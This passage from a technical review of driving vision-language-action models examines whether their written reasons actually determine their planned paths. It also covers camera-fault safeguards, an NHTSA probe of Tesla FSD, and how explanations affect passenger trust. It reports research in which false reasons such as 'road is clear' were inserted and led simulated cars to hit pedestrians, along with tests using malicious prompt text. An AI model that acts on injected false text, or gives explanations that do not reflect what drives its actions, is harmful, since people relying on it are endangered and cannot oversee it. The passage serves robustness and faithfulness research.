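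The percentage alone doesn't establish that this coupling is weak, as Manalu and colleagues call it, because the right amount of movement depends on the edit. Changing the side of a small nudge might require a shift of only a metre or so, while changing from keeping speed to stopping requires far more. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared ends up 39 metres short of one that keeps its speed for Alpamayo's 6.4-second horizon, and the ADE between the two paths is about 13.5 metres. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, which would be far too little for a stop. Reporting each type of edit separately, alongside the movement it requires, would show how closely the path follows the words.

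The camera effect is also an imperfect basis for comparison. A model given black images will probably write different reasons, so some of the camera effect may come through those reasons. DriveLM-Agent scored very differently with black images than with zeroed features, which suggests that a black image can disturb a model in ways unrelated to losing information about the road.

#### Matching the stated direction

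Manalu and colleagues also checked, without changing the stated reasons, whether each model's path ended on the side those reasons named. Alpamayo-1.5's path did in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), and Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121 (49%). AutoVLA's path ended on the named side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%).

The low scores may partly reflect how the test works. A car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. A fairer test would measure the nudge relative to the lane.

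AutoVLA's high scores show that its words describe its path well, but the words seem to have little influence on the path. Rewriting its decision moved the path no more than 10% as much as changing the camera input did. AutoVLA's inputs also include a driving instruction, which could determine both the stated direction and the path and so explain why they match. Alpamayo-1.5's words do influence its path, though they describe it poorly.

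#### Removing the object that the reasons cite

For each scene, Manalu and colleagues located the object that the model gave as its reason, erased it from every camera view along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. People checked the edited images and discarded those where traces of the object remained, leaving 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the three models still cited the removed object in its new reasons, which counts in their favour.

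This is good evidence that the objects in the reasons come from the images. It doesn't rule out invented objects, because the test could erase only objects that were in the images. The images were also undamaged apart from the edit, so the result may not hold in fog.

The planned path didn't always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path. Manalu and colleagues describe such mismatches but don't say how common they are.

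### False reasons that stop the car

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that changing Alpamayo-1.5's stated reasons can have a large effect on its driving. They ran the model on an empty street in the CARLA simulator and replaced its reasons at every step with text about an obstacle. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal when the text described a car in the way, and 14.9 metres less when it described a pedestrian. As a check, they reinserted the model's own words through the same software, which left individual plans exactly the same.

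The opposite error was more dangerous. When a real pedestrian was near the curb, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped if it wrote its own reasons. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced those reasons with text saying that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. It also hit the pedestrian in three of four trials when the pedestrian stood in the centre of the lane. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The text therefore seems to have less influence when the obstacle is more prominent in the image.

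These results conflict less with those of Manalu and colleagues than the 20 metres suggest. In a single plan, the text about a car shortened the distance covered in two seconds by only 0.39 metres. The effect grew because the model received the same false reason each time it planned. A model that repeatedly invents or overlooks an obstacle could build up an error in the same way.

The two studies also agree about ORION. A braking explanation from one of its own runs shortened its planned distance by 0.437 metres on average. The same explanation with its words shuffled shortened it by 0.429 metres, and the single word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.846 metres. Yet ORION's stated action matched its speed plan in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene, probably because both respond to the same images. Checking whether the words match the driving would have made ORION look more faithful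 than Alpamayo-1.5.

Nguyen and colleagues treat their Alpamayo figures as upper bounds, because the model learned from real roads and may rely more on text when the images look unfamiliar. The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but note that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger underlying VLM and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

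In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave each of four models five incompatible sets of reasons for a single nuScenes scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. The reasons included braking for a red light and turning left, and the researchers masked the images and ego history in turn. Alpamayo-1.5 planned nearly the same path whichever reasons it received, even with both masked. OpenREAD, another driving VLA, responded to the reasons only when the images were masked, and more clearly when the ego history was masked too.

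Chembu and colleagues conclude that the stated reasons don't affect how these models drive in this scene. A single scene is weak evidence for any broader claim. They could also have found no effect because the new text never reached the part of the model that plans the path. In two larger experiments, changing Alpamayo-1.5's words did change its path, so those experiments deserve more weight.

In the main part of the benchmark, 13 models answer questions about changed scenes, such as what the car would do if the light were red, and plan a path for each scene. Accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to error in the planned paths (a correlation of −0.1). ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of the changed scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34%. But only the text described the change. The cameras still showed the original scene, so a model that ignores a sentence about a red light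 when the cameras show a green one may be doing the right thing.

### A hazard the model encodes but doesn't brake for

A driving model can detect a hazard and still plan an unsafe path. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal image features could tell the scenes with the obstacle from those without it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.8%. Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied.

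The model also failed when it could keep replanning. In 24 reconstructed real scenes, the car had to brake to avoid a vehicle that stopped ahead. It drove about 2 metres per second slower than in the same scenes when the other vehicle kept moving, but it still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24.

Cercola and colleagues tested whether the model could plan a stop at all by giving its path generator the exact position of the obstacle and penalizing plans that went too far, without changing the model's weights. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%, and collisions in the 24 scenes fell to zero. The paths that still hit the obstacle were all in cases where it was 8 metres away, which sometimes left no room to stop. The model could therefore encode the hazard and plan a stop, but encoding the hazard didn't reliably lead it to plan one. Cercola and colleagues call this a "perception–action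 binding gap".

They then used 120 clips of real driving to test what the plan does depend on. Removing the ego history changed the planned motion along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks, the ratio was about 12. Swapping in reasons from another clip had the smallest effect. The images mattered much more for sideways motion.

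The ratio of 12 is easy to misread because removing the ego history removes the car's speed, which any planner needs to predict where the car will be in six seconds. Also, on a clear road, keeping the same speed is the right plan with or without images. The matched scenes with and without an obstacle are better evidence because the images should change the plan there.

Another of their tests has a similar weakness. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the curb, and none required the car to brake, so a careful human driver might have produced the same result.

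Cercola and colleagues also turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased by 0.41 metres, when braking would have shortened it. All the hazards that required braking were synthetic or edited, because recorded human driving rarely includes such situations. The collision rates therefore don't predict how often the model would crash on real roads.

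### Why the studies disagree about vision

Blanking the cameras left VAD's plans almost unchanged, and Song and colleagues' planner did as well without images as with them. But blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. Several differences between the studies could explain these conflicting results.

Song and colleagues gave their planners the recent path, speed and navigation goal as text, so the planners could easily continue the existing motion. In Alpamayo, the images can affect the path without going through the text the model generates.

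When the car in most recorded drives keeps moving as it was, a model can learn to predict speed with little use of the images. Tests on similar drives don't expose this shortcut, but Cercola and colleagues exposed it by adding obstacles that required braking.

The ego history gives the car's speed but doesn't show where the road bends next. A model can therefore depend on its cameras for steering but make little use of them for braking. A single average displacement error (ADE) figure combines steering and braking errors, so it can hide this difference.

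Comparing paths directly can reveal changes that scores and errors miss. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 scenarios with eight kinds of image damage. Heavy fog raised the model's average error only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres, but 47.3% of its paths moved by more than 5 metres, measured as the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points. On this measure, 5 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point.

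An action can depend on the cameras even when the stated reasons do not. The written reasons changed in only 33.8% of the fog cases, even though Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted a single different word as a change. So in at least 13.5% of cases (47.3 minus 33.8), the path changed enough to pass the threshold while the reasons stayed word for word the same. With the heaviest noise, the figure is at least 17.9%.

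On average, the paths moved 5.3 times as much when the stated reasons changed as when they stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a change in the reasons as a warning that the path is unreliable. A badly damaged image may change both the reasons and the path, so this warning could work even if the reasons don't influence the path. It also means the figure isn't evidence enough to conclude that the changed reasons caused the movement.

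### An experiment that would separate the causes

Varying the images and the reasons independently in the same model can settle the disagreement. The invented figures below show a model's planned travel distance, in metres, over six seconds.

| | Reasons: "The road is clear" | Reasons: "A car has stopped ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| **Images of a clear road** | 60 | 55 |
| **Images of a stopped car** | 30 | 20 |

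If the model writes accurate reasons in both scenes, the stopped car shortens its plan from 60 to 20 metres. Changing only the images accounts for 30 to 35 of those 40 metres, and changing only the words accounts for 5 to 10. This model therefore brakes mainly because of its camera input and only slightly because of its stated reason. If the lower row instead read 58 and 22, the words would account for nearly all of the braking, and a false "road is clear" would be very dangerous.

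None of these studies fills in the whole table for one model in the kind of scenes it was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues came closest with their real obstacles and false text, but in an unfamiliar simulator. A tester who wants to complete it should take these steps:

1. Use the model's normal cameras and frame rate, and choose scenes where the hazard requires a clear change of speed or direction.
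2. Prepare matched images with the hazard present and removed, then add fogged and black versions.
3. Repeat each combination at several speeds, with an ego history that is physically consistent with each speed.
4. Include a paraphrase and the model's own reinserted reasons as controls.
5. Start the path generator from the same random noise every time. Resetting one seed at the start may not be enough, because longer text can use up more random numbers before the path begins.
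6. Report movement along the road and across it separately, and whether the path avoids the hazard.
7. Let the car keep replanning in a simulator, since small errors in single plans can accumulate.

Checking that the stated reasons and the path agree can't replace this experiment. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) also argue this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse, so a better path isn't evidence of better reasons.

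Their strict standard for faithfulness requires that if a tester changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car plans a right turn and the images cannot restore the original path. A model that met this standard would have the same number twice in each column of the table. Its stated reason would fully account for its action, which is what someone using the reason as evidence after a crash would want. But it would also lose the protection that the cameras gave when Nguyen and colleagues told Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear and it still stopped for the car in its lane.

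## Safeguards in a running vehicle

Software can stop an unsupported answer by checking frames as they arrive, flagging unusable frames to the language model, changing how the model selects words, or blocking its output. Checking frames as they arrive takes little compute and works even with a badly trained VLM, but it doesn't show whether the damage matters to a particular question.

### Checking the camera before the model runs

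Lost frames are the easiest fault to detect. Frames normally carry a counter and a timestamp, so software can find a gap or a repeated frame without examining the picture. A camera that keeps sending black frames with valid counters and timestamps passes that check, so software has to examine the pixels to detect the fault.

| Fault | What the software looks for | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
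| Black frames | Nearly all pixels close to zero | An unlit road at night |
| Dirt or droplets | A blurred patch that stays in place while the scene moves | A car that is standing still |
| Glare | Many pixels at maximum brightness | Snow, or a glare spot that is small but covers the car ahead |
| Fog or blur | Few sharp edges and low contrast | A plain wall or an empty snowy road |

The weakest glare in Mammen and colleagues' tests whitened at most about 5% of a frame. An alarm set to trigger when 10% of the frame is whitened would not go off, even if the glare covered the only relevant vehicle.

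A trained classifier can replace these rules. It scores each frame, and the software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second and the classifier wrongly flags one good frame in a thousand, or 36 an hour. Waiting for ten flagged frames in a row would remove nearly all of these false alarms if the errors were independent. But the errors cluster, because a scene that fools the classifier, such as a snowy verge, stays in view for many frames, so waiting removes fewer false alarms. Waiting also delays every real alarm by about a second, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres.

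#### Detection rates from the RoboSense contest

Some published detection rates come from a contest in which VLMs answered questions about damage to the images, so they don't describe dedicated camera software. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of five robotics contests held with the IROS 2025 conference. One of them, "Driving with Language", was based on DriveBench. Teams answered driving questions first about clean images and then about corrupted ones, and could fine-tune their models on DriveBench, according to the rules in *Track #1* (RoboSense Challenge, 2025).

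The table gives scores from the corrupted phase, in percent, for the five winning teams and the organizers' baseline.

| Team | Questions about the corruption | Multiple-choice perception | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQL | 100 | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| UCAS-CSU | 99.0 | 84.7 | 56.8 |
| AutoRobots | 99.0 | 63.3 | 58.4 |
| CVML | 90.4 | 58.2 | 52.9 |
| UQMM | 51.9 | 70.4 | 54.1 |
| Baseline (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 81.7 | 78.6 | 43.7 |

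TQL answered every corruption question correctly but got only 53% of the multiple-choice perception questions right, 25 points below the baseline. UQMM scored lowest on the corruption questions but beat TQL by 17 points on the perception questions. A model that can identify image corruption therefore doesn't necessarily answer perception questions well despite it, and testers should score the two abilities separately.

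The 100% score is also less impressive as a detection rate than it looks. The scores are consistent with a set of 104 corruption questions, and a model that answers all of them correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. TQL trained its model on corrupted and synthetic data, so the model may have learned to recognize software-generated fog, and real dirt on a lens may look different. The results also don't include the false-alarm rate on clean images, which is needed to choose a detection threshold for a car.

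The results also do not show how much the corruption reduced accuracy, because the questions changed along with the images. Judging by the scores, the clean phase had 53 multiple-choice perception questions and the corrupted phase had 98. The baseline's overall score rose from 42.5% to 43.7%. Reported scores for the second-placed team, UCAS-CSU, also conflict. *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (Wu and Luo, 2025) reports 70.87% on clean data and 72.85% on corrupted data, but the official table lists 66.14% and 56.75%. The official figures are safer for comparing teams. A follow-up contest, RoboWorld Challenge (2026), again includes a driving-with-language track.

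### Tesla's detector under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver supervises, and it monitors the road using only cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether this detector misses poor visibility or warns the driver too late. Any safeguard that relies on camera status needs such a detector, so the case is relevant here even though it does not concern a language explanation.

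NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

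Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Even a complete count of crashes wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how often the detector worked.

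NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated July 2, would serve as a checklist for testing any camera-health detector. It asks Tesla for:

- counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses, with the thresholds behind them;
- the time from an obstruction first coming into view to its detection, and from detection to an alert;
- the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognize;
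- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime;
- any changes that reduced false alarms or needless braking, and whether they led to more misses.

The agency also wants the tests behind "direct photon-counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the degradation caused by glare. Using raw sensor readings can preserve detail that image processing would discard, but it can't recover light levels beyond the sensor's range.

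The latest available official document, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), shows the investigation still open. On August 6, the agency gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on driver alerts and on reducing false alarms. There was no sign of a recall or closure by early December 2026.

### Blocking the answer or telling the model

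Once a check has flagged a camera, software can withhold its frames and block any answer about its view. A question about the rear-left camera then gets the fixed reply "rear-left camera unavailable". This takes almost no computing time and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. It suits DriveBench's questions, many of which name the camera. A request to "describe the scene" is harder to handle, because software can't easily tell which sentences depend on the flagged camera. It has to block the whole description or let some doubtful sentences through.

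Such a block also misses the cases that DriveAnswer tests, where every camera works but none shows the evidence needed to answer. Each false alarm, meanwhile, withholds an answer that the image would have supported.

The car can still act on bad frames after the text is blocked. In Alpamayo, the action expert draws on the VLM's internal state, so it can plan a path from a black image even when no text is shown. In DriveVLM's design, a conventional planner uses the VLM's written decision, so it needs a fallback, such as slowing down, when no decision arrives.

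Instead of blocking answers, the vehicle can add the camera's status to the prompt and let the model answer what the remaining images support. A specific notice is more useful than a yes/no flag. In Fauzan and Surya's fog tests, Qwen3-VL-2B still identified 97% of objects at a visibility of 62.5 metres, so blocking every answer in fog would discard many good ones. But a car at 100 km/h needs about 106 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the notice gives the visibility in metres, the planner can reduce speed while the model keeps answering questions about nearby objects.

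The model can still answer despite the notice. Pramono and colleagues told GPT-5 Pro to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, but it answered about a third of the unanswerable cases anyway.

The prompt can also be corrupted before it reaches the model. *RoboDriveVLM*, a December 2025 paper, tested five kinds of prompt corruption on VLM-based planners: wrong characters, missing words, a driver's spoken command, chatter in the cabin and malicious text. Missing words raised the average path error of the paper's own camera-only planner from 0.43 to 1.92 metres. With cabin chatter, OpenEMMA, another VLM-based planner, failed to produce a valid path in about half the cases. A camera warning sent as text can be corrupted in the same ways, so the software that blocks answers should receive the camera status separately from the prompt.

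### Favouring words that the real image supports

Contrastive decoding works inside the model, while it is choosing each word. The software runs the model on the real image v and on a distorted copy v′, then scores every candidate token y:

score(y) = log p(y | q, v) + α × [log p(y | q, v) − log p(y | q, v′)]

Here q is the question plus the words generated so far, and α sets the strength of the correction. The part in brackets is positive when a word is more likely with the real image than with the distorted one. Implementations usually exclude words that are very unlikely with the real image, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities could otherwise favor a nonsensical word.

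Suppose the model assigns 60% to "going ahead" and 40% to "turning" when given the real image, but 80% and 20% when given the distorted copy. With α = 1, each answer's score corresponds to its real-image probability squared, divided by its distorted-copy probability. This gives 0.45 for "going ahead" and 0.80 for "turning", or 36% and 64% after rescaling to add up to one. The model's answer changes to "turning" because the real image makes that answer more likely than it is by default, as measured with the distorted copy.

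A dead camera gives the method no visual evidence to favour. A distorted copy of a black image is about as empty as the original, so the term in brackets stays close to zero and the model gives its usual guess. VEA has the same limit because it emphasizes relevant parts of the image, and a black image has none.

In fog, contrastive decoding can even discourage abstention. A heavily distorted copy tends to make "cannot tell" more likely, and the formula then counts that against it:

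| Candidate answer | Foggy image | Distorted copy | After contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 50% | 40% | 52% |
| Turning | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| Cannot tell | 30% | 50% | 15% |

These figures are invented, but any model that abstains more as images get worse will show the same effect. A fair test of contrastive decoding therefore has to include unanswerable questions and allow abstention. Training a model to abstain targets the problem more directly, and the two methods could work against each other.

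The second run roughly doubles the computation per token. With six full-size cameras, it adds another 8,400 visual tokens to process at the start of each answer. Running both versions in parallel saves time but takes more memory.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

The software can also check an answer before showing it by running the model again without the image. If the answer is the same, the software flags it as possibly unsupported. Comparing only the words would flag many good answers, because the model's usual guess without the image is often right.

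Comparing probabilities works better. The change that the image makes, in bits, is

D = Σ p(a | q, v) × log₂ [p(a | q, v) / p(a | q, no image)]

where the sum covers all the possible answers. Suppose again that a vehicle in c1's position goes ahead 80% of the time, and that the model's probability without an image reflects this.

| Front-camera image | Probability of going ahead | Answer | D |
|---|---|---|---|
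| Clear, with the car facing straight ahead | 99% | Going ahead | 0.26 bits |
| Foggy, with a slightly angled outline | 67% | Going ahead | 0.07 bits |
| Black | 80% | Going ahead | 0 bits |

All three answers are the same, but a threshold of 0.15 bits would pass the first and hold back the other two. Catching the black image is the least useful success, since a simple pixel check would have done it with far less computation.

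A large D shows only that the image influenced the answer. When GPT-4o mistook motion blur for speed, the image probably changed its answer a lot, and for the worse. D also depends on how the software removes the image, since using a black image and zeroing the visual features could give very different values for the same answer.

For free text, the software can feed the finished answer back to the model without the image and get the probability of every word in a single pass, instead of generating a second answer. If "red" in "the light is red" is just as likely without the image, the software should flag that word. However, the car has to wait for the complete answer before showing any of it. A system that always asks the same question can store the no-image probabilities of a fixed set of answers in advance, unless the prompt includes ego history, which keeps changing.

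### Adding lidar and radar

The paper *RoboDriveVLM* also proposes giving the VLM data from sensors other than cameras. Its planner, of the same name, converts lidar and radar readings into overhead images and processes them along with the camera images. The benchmark uses nuScenes scenes with six sensor corruptions (darkness, brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur), each at three strengths. All six affect the camera images, and all but darkness also affect the lidar data.

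The table compares performance on clean data with the average over the six corruptions, calculated from the published results.

| Planner | Path error, clean → corrupted (m) | Collision rate, clean → corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD (no language) | 0.66 → 0.94 | 0.13 → 0.65 |
| VAD (no language) | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.22 → 0.52 |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.45 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 → 1.09 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
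| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.18 → 0.25 |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.14 → 0.18 |
| The same, with test-time adaptation | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.14 → 0.15 |

The paper concludes that language-based planners are more robust than the others under most sensor corruptions, but still not robust enough. Its measures divide the corrupted result by the clean one and add a penalty for failed outputs:

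score = (corrupted average / clean average) × (1 + invalid outputs / all samples)

One version uses path error and the other uses collision rate. Lower is better, and 100% means no change from clean data.

Dividing by the clean-data collision rate makes planners that start out badly look robust. In fog, UniAD's collision rate was 0.56% and OpenEMMA's was 0.57%, yet their collision scores were 431% and 100%, because OpenEMMA had crashed about as often on clean data. OpenEMMA's path error was also nearly the same under all six corruptions, between 1.08 and 1.10 metres. This steadiness may come from the five seconds of past speed and curvature that OpenEMMA receives. The published results include no run without images that could rule this out.

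Penalizing failed outputs is better than ignoring them, but the penalty is too weak. It can at most double the score, and the averages still leave out the failed cases. Under malicious prompts, DriveVLM produced 673 invalid outputs and got a collision score of 83%, which looks safer than its result on clean data. The paper acknowledges that the excluded cases may have been the worst ones. A tester could avoid this bias by scoring the path the car would actually take after each failed output, such as an emergency stop.

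Lidar and radar helped. In fog, the path error of the camera-only version rose from 0.43 to 0.62 metres, while that of the version with all three sensors rose only from 0.39 to 0.41. The exception was darkness, where the three-sensor version's error rose to 0.57 metres, its largest increase, even though the lidar data were undamaged, so the planner still depended heavily on its cameras.

Test-time adaptation, the paper's other remedy, adjusts the model's weights using 32 unlabelled samples before the test. For each sample, the model plans one path from the cameras, one from the lidar and one from all the sensors. The path with the highest probability becomes the training target. This lowered the path error in darkness to 0.50 metres but slightly raised it under the other five sensor corruptions. It also cut invalid outputs under malicious prompts from 2,916 to 32.

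The method assumes that the most confident path is the most reliable. But Qwen3.5-9B stayed just as confident under glare while making more errors, so a path from a damaged camera could easily become the target. Adaptation also gives the model weights that the manufacturer never tested, and a car that has adapted to fog may have to adapt again when the fog clears.

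## What unsupported explanations do to passengers and safety drivers

When water covered the lens in DriveBench, most models listed traffic signals and pedestrians that the image didn't show. A car that explains its driving aloud could similarly announce that it is "slowing for traffic ahead" when its camera is dirty. A city street nearly always has traffic ahead, so a passenger in the back seat can rarely prove the explanation wrong. Such a generic explanation may therefore preserve the passenger's trust after the car's perception has failed.

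Suppose a passenger is 90% sure that the car's perception is working, then compares the car's explanation with the view through the window. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented, and the last two columns follow from Bayes' rule.

| The car says | Matches the view if perception works | Matches if it has failed | Passenger's confidence after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
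| "Slowing for traffic ahead" | 95% | 85% | 91% | 75% |
| "Slowing for the cyclist on the right" | 95% | 10% | 99% | 33% |

If perception has failed, the generic sentence still matches the view 85% of the time, and the passenger stays about 90% sure that all is well. The specific sentence is wrong 90% of the time, and each error cuts the passenger's confidence to 33%. If real passengers reason like this, wrong details should reduce their trust and vague sentences should barely change it. Experiments clearly support the first prediction and partly support the second.

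### Wrong reasons make good driving look bad

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States short simulated videos of a self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations three times. The car drove identically and correctly each time, and only its spoken and written explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, it gave one of these explanations:

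- **Correct:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** the same sentence with a cyclist instead of the pedestrian.
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The ratings run from 0 to 10. The last row is the percentage who said, in a yes/no choice, that they would rather rely on the car than take control.

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
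|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

A wrong reason alone lowered participants' confidence in the driving by 29%, although the driving was the same. Their confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the car described an action that would have caused a crash. But their general trust in self-driving cars barely changed between the start and end of the session.

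Participants may have judged the car fairly. If one system produces both the explanations and the driving, a wrong explanation is some evidence that its perception is faulty. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the explanations and the driving are connected, which varies between models.

The study probably overstates how often passengers would notice such errors, because two thirds of the explanations were wrong, participants could compare three versions of each scene, and they were watching the road. Kaufman and colleagues also cite research outside driving in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system.

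### Vague reasons keep passengers calm

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) compared vague explanations with specific ones. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people each took three rides of about four minutes in a self-driving car that always drove safely. On one ride, the car used only general terms, such as "vehicle" for a motorbike and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. On the other two, it gave specific explanations, some of which contained errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had errors in 1 of 22 explanations, and the other in 12 of 24.

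Participants rated their feelings on seven-point scales and pressed a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

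Omeiza and colleagues expected passengers to feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones, but the data did not support this. Passengers did feel as safe with vague explanations as in a car whose explanations were nearly always right, which is enough to support the idea that vagueness preserves trust. They were 1.1 points less anxious on the vague ride than on the ride where half the explanations were wrong (p = 0.003), and they pressed the button less than half as often (p = 0.002).

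The other two differences are less certain. Perceived safety was a point higher on the vague ride than on the error-filled one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the feeling of wanting to take over, the study reports a corrected p-value of 0.017. Recalculating from the published rankings suggests that this figure is uncorrected and that the corrected one is about 0.05. The same calculation reproduces the study's corrected figures for anxiety.

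The participants' comments, which Omeiza and colleagues also reported in a 2024 preprint, were mixed on the vague explanations. One person wrote that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because the explanation was correct. Five found the vague explanations reassuring, compared with two and none for the two sets of specific explanations. But six found the vague explanations unintelligible, and seven complained about their timing. After the ride with 12 errors, 25 of the 39 participants called the explanations implausible.

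There is evidence that vague wording keeps passengers calm by giving them fewer errors to notice, but much less evidence that it leads to dangerous overtrust. The vague ride had no set number of perception errors, so the study did not compare vague and specific descriptions of the same failures. All the errors were also harmless. To demonstrate overtrust, an experiment would need a failure that endangers the passenger and a way for the passenger to respond, such as a stop button.

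An explanation that contains no information may also improve how people see a system. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 users of a nutrition app a real explanation, an empty one or none. Omeiza and colleagues cite this work as evidence that empty explanations can have positive effects similar to those of real ones, though choosing a meal is very different from riding in a car.

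These results create a poor incentive, because a developer who tunes a car's explanations for passenger comfort could improve the ratings by removing details, without improving the car's perception.

### Explanations written by language models

Neither main experiment used explanations from a language model. Kaufman and colleagues wrote their own, and Omeiza and colleagues edited the output of a program that fills in sentence templates. Studies of model-written explanations have mostly measured whether people like them.

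In *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 compared side by side the explanations from UniDrive, a driving VLM, and Video-LLaMA, a general video model. For each scene, they chose which explanation was more useful, which was more accurate and which was more trustworthy. The paper reports that they preferred UniDrive's richer, more detailed text, and calls this a step towards trust. If that text was also more accurate, the comparison can't show how much of the preference came from accuracy and how much from fluent detail.

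*Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) measured the trust of 45 experienced drivers before and after they read a model's answers about driving scenarios, including one in which a car overturned after meeting a sudden obstacle. This design can detect a change in trust, but testing whether trust follows accuracy would also require fluent answers that are wrong.

The style of an explanation can affect people separately from its accuracy. In *The impact of explanation design on user perception* (2025), 270 people watched simulated driving with a rational explanation, an emotional one or none, and the style significantly affected their responses.

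There seems to be no published experiment in which passengers hear fluent explanations that a model produced without usable images. Researchers could easily build one from a no-image test by recording a model's explanations for clear and black images of the same scenes, then playing them to people who can see the road and people who can't. If only those who can't see the road trusted both sets of explanations equally, the problem would be that they couldn't check them. If those who can see it did too, people would be accepting the explanations without checking.

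### Who can check, and how quickly

The same explanation poses different risks to different listeners. The table lists what each listener can check. Its last column is inferred from their situations rather than taken from experiments.

| Listener | What they can compare the reason with | Time available | Main risk of a generic reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger watching the road | The view through the windows | A few seconds, with no duty to act | Not asking for a stop when one is needed |
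| Passenger on a phone | Almost nothing | The event is often over by the time they look up | Accepting any plausible reason |
| Driver asked to take over | The road, after looking up | Often less than 7 seconds | Losing time by listening |
| Safety driver, who supervises a test car | The road, continuously | Often a second or two | Assuming that the car has seen a hazard |
| Remote operator | Camera images and other sensor data | Seconds if the car is moving, longer if it has stopped | Not knowing which sensor to distrust |

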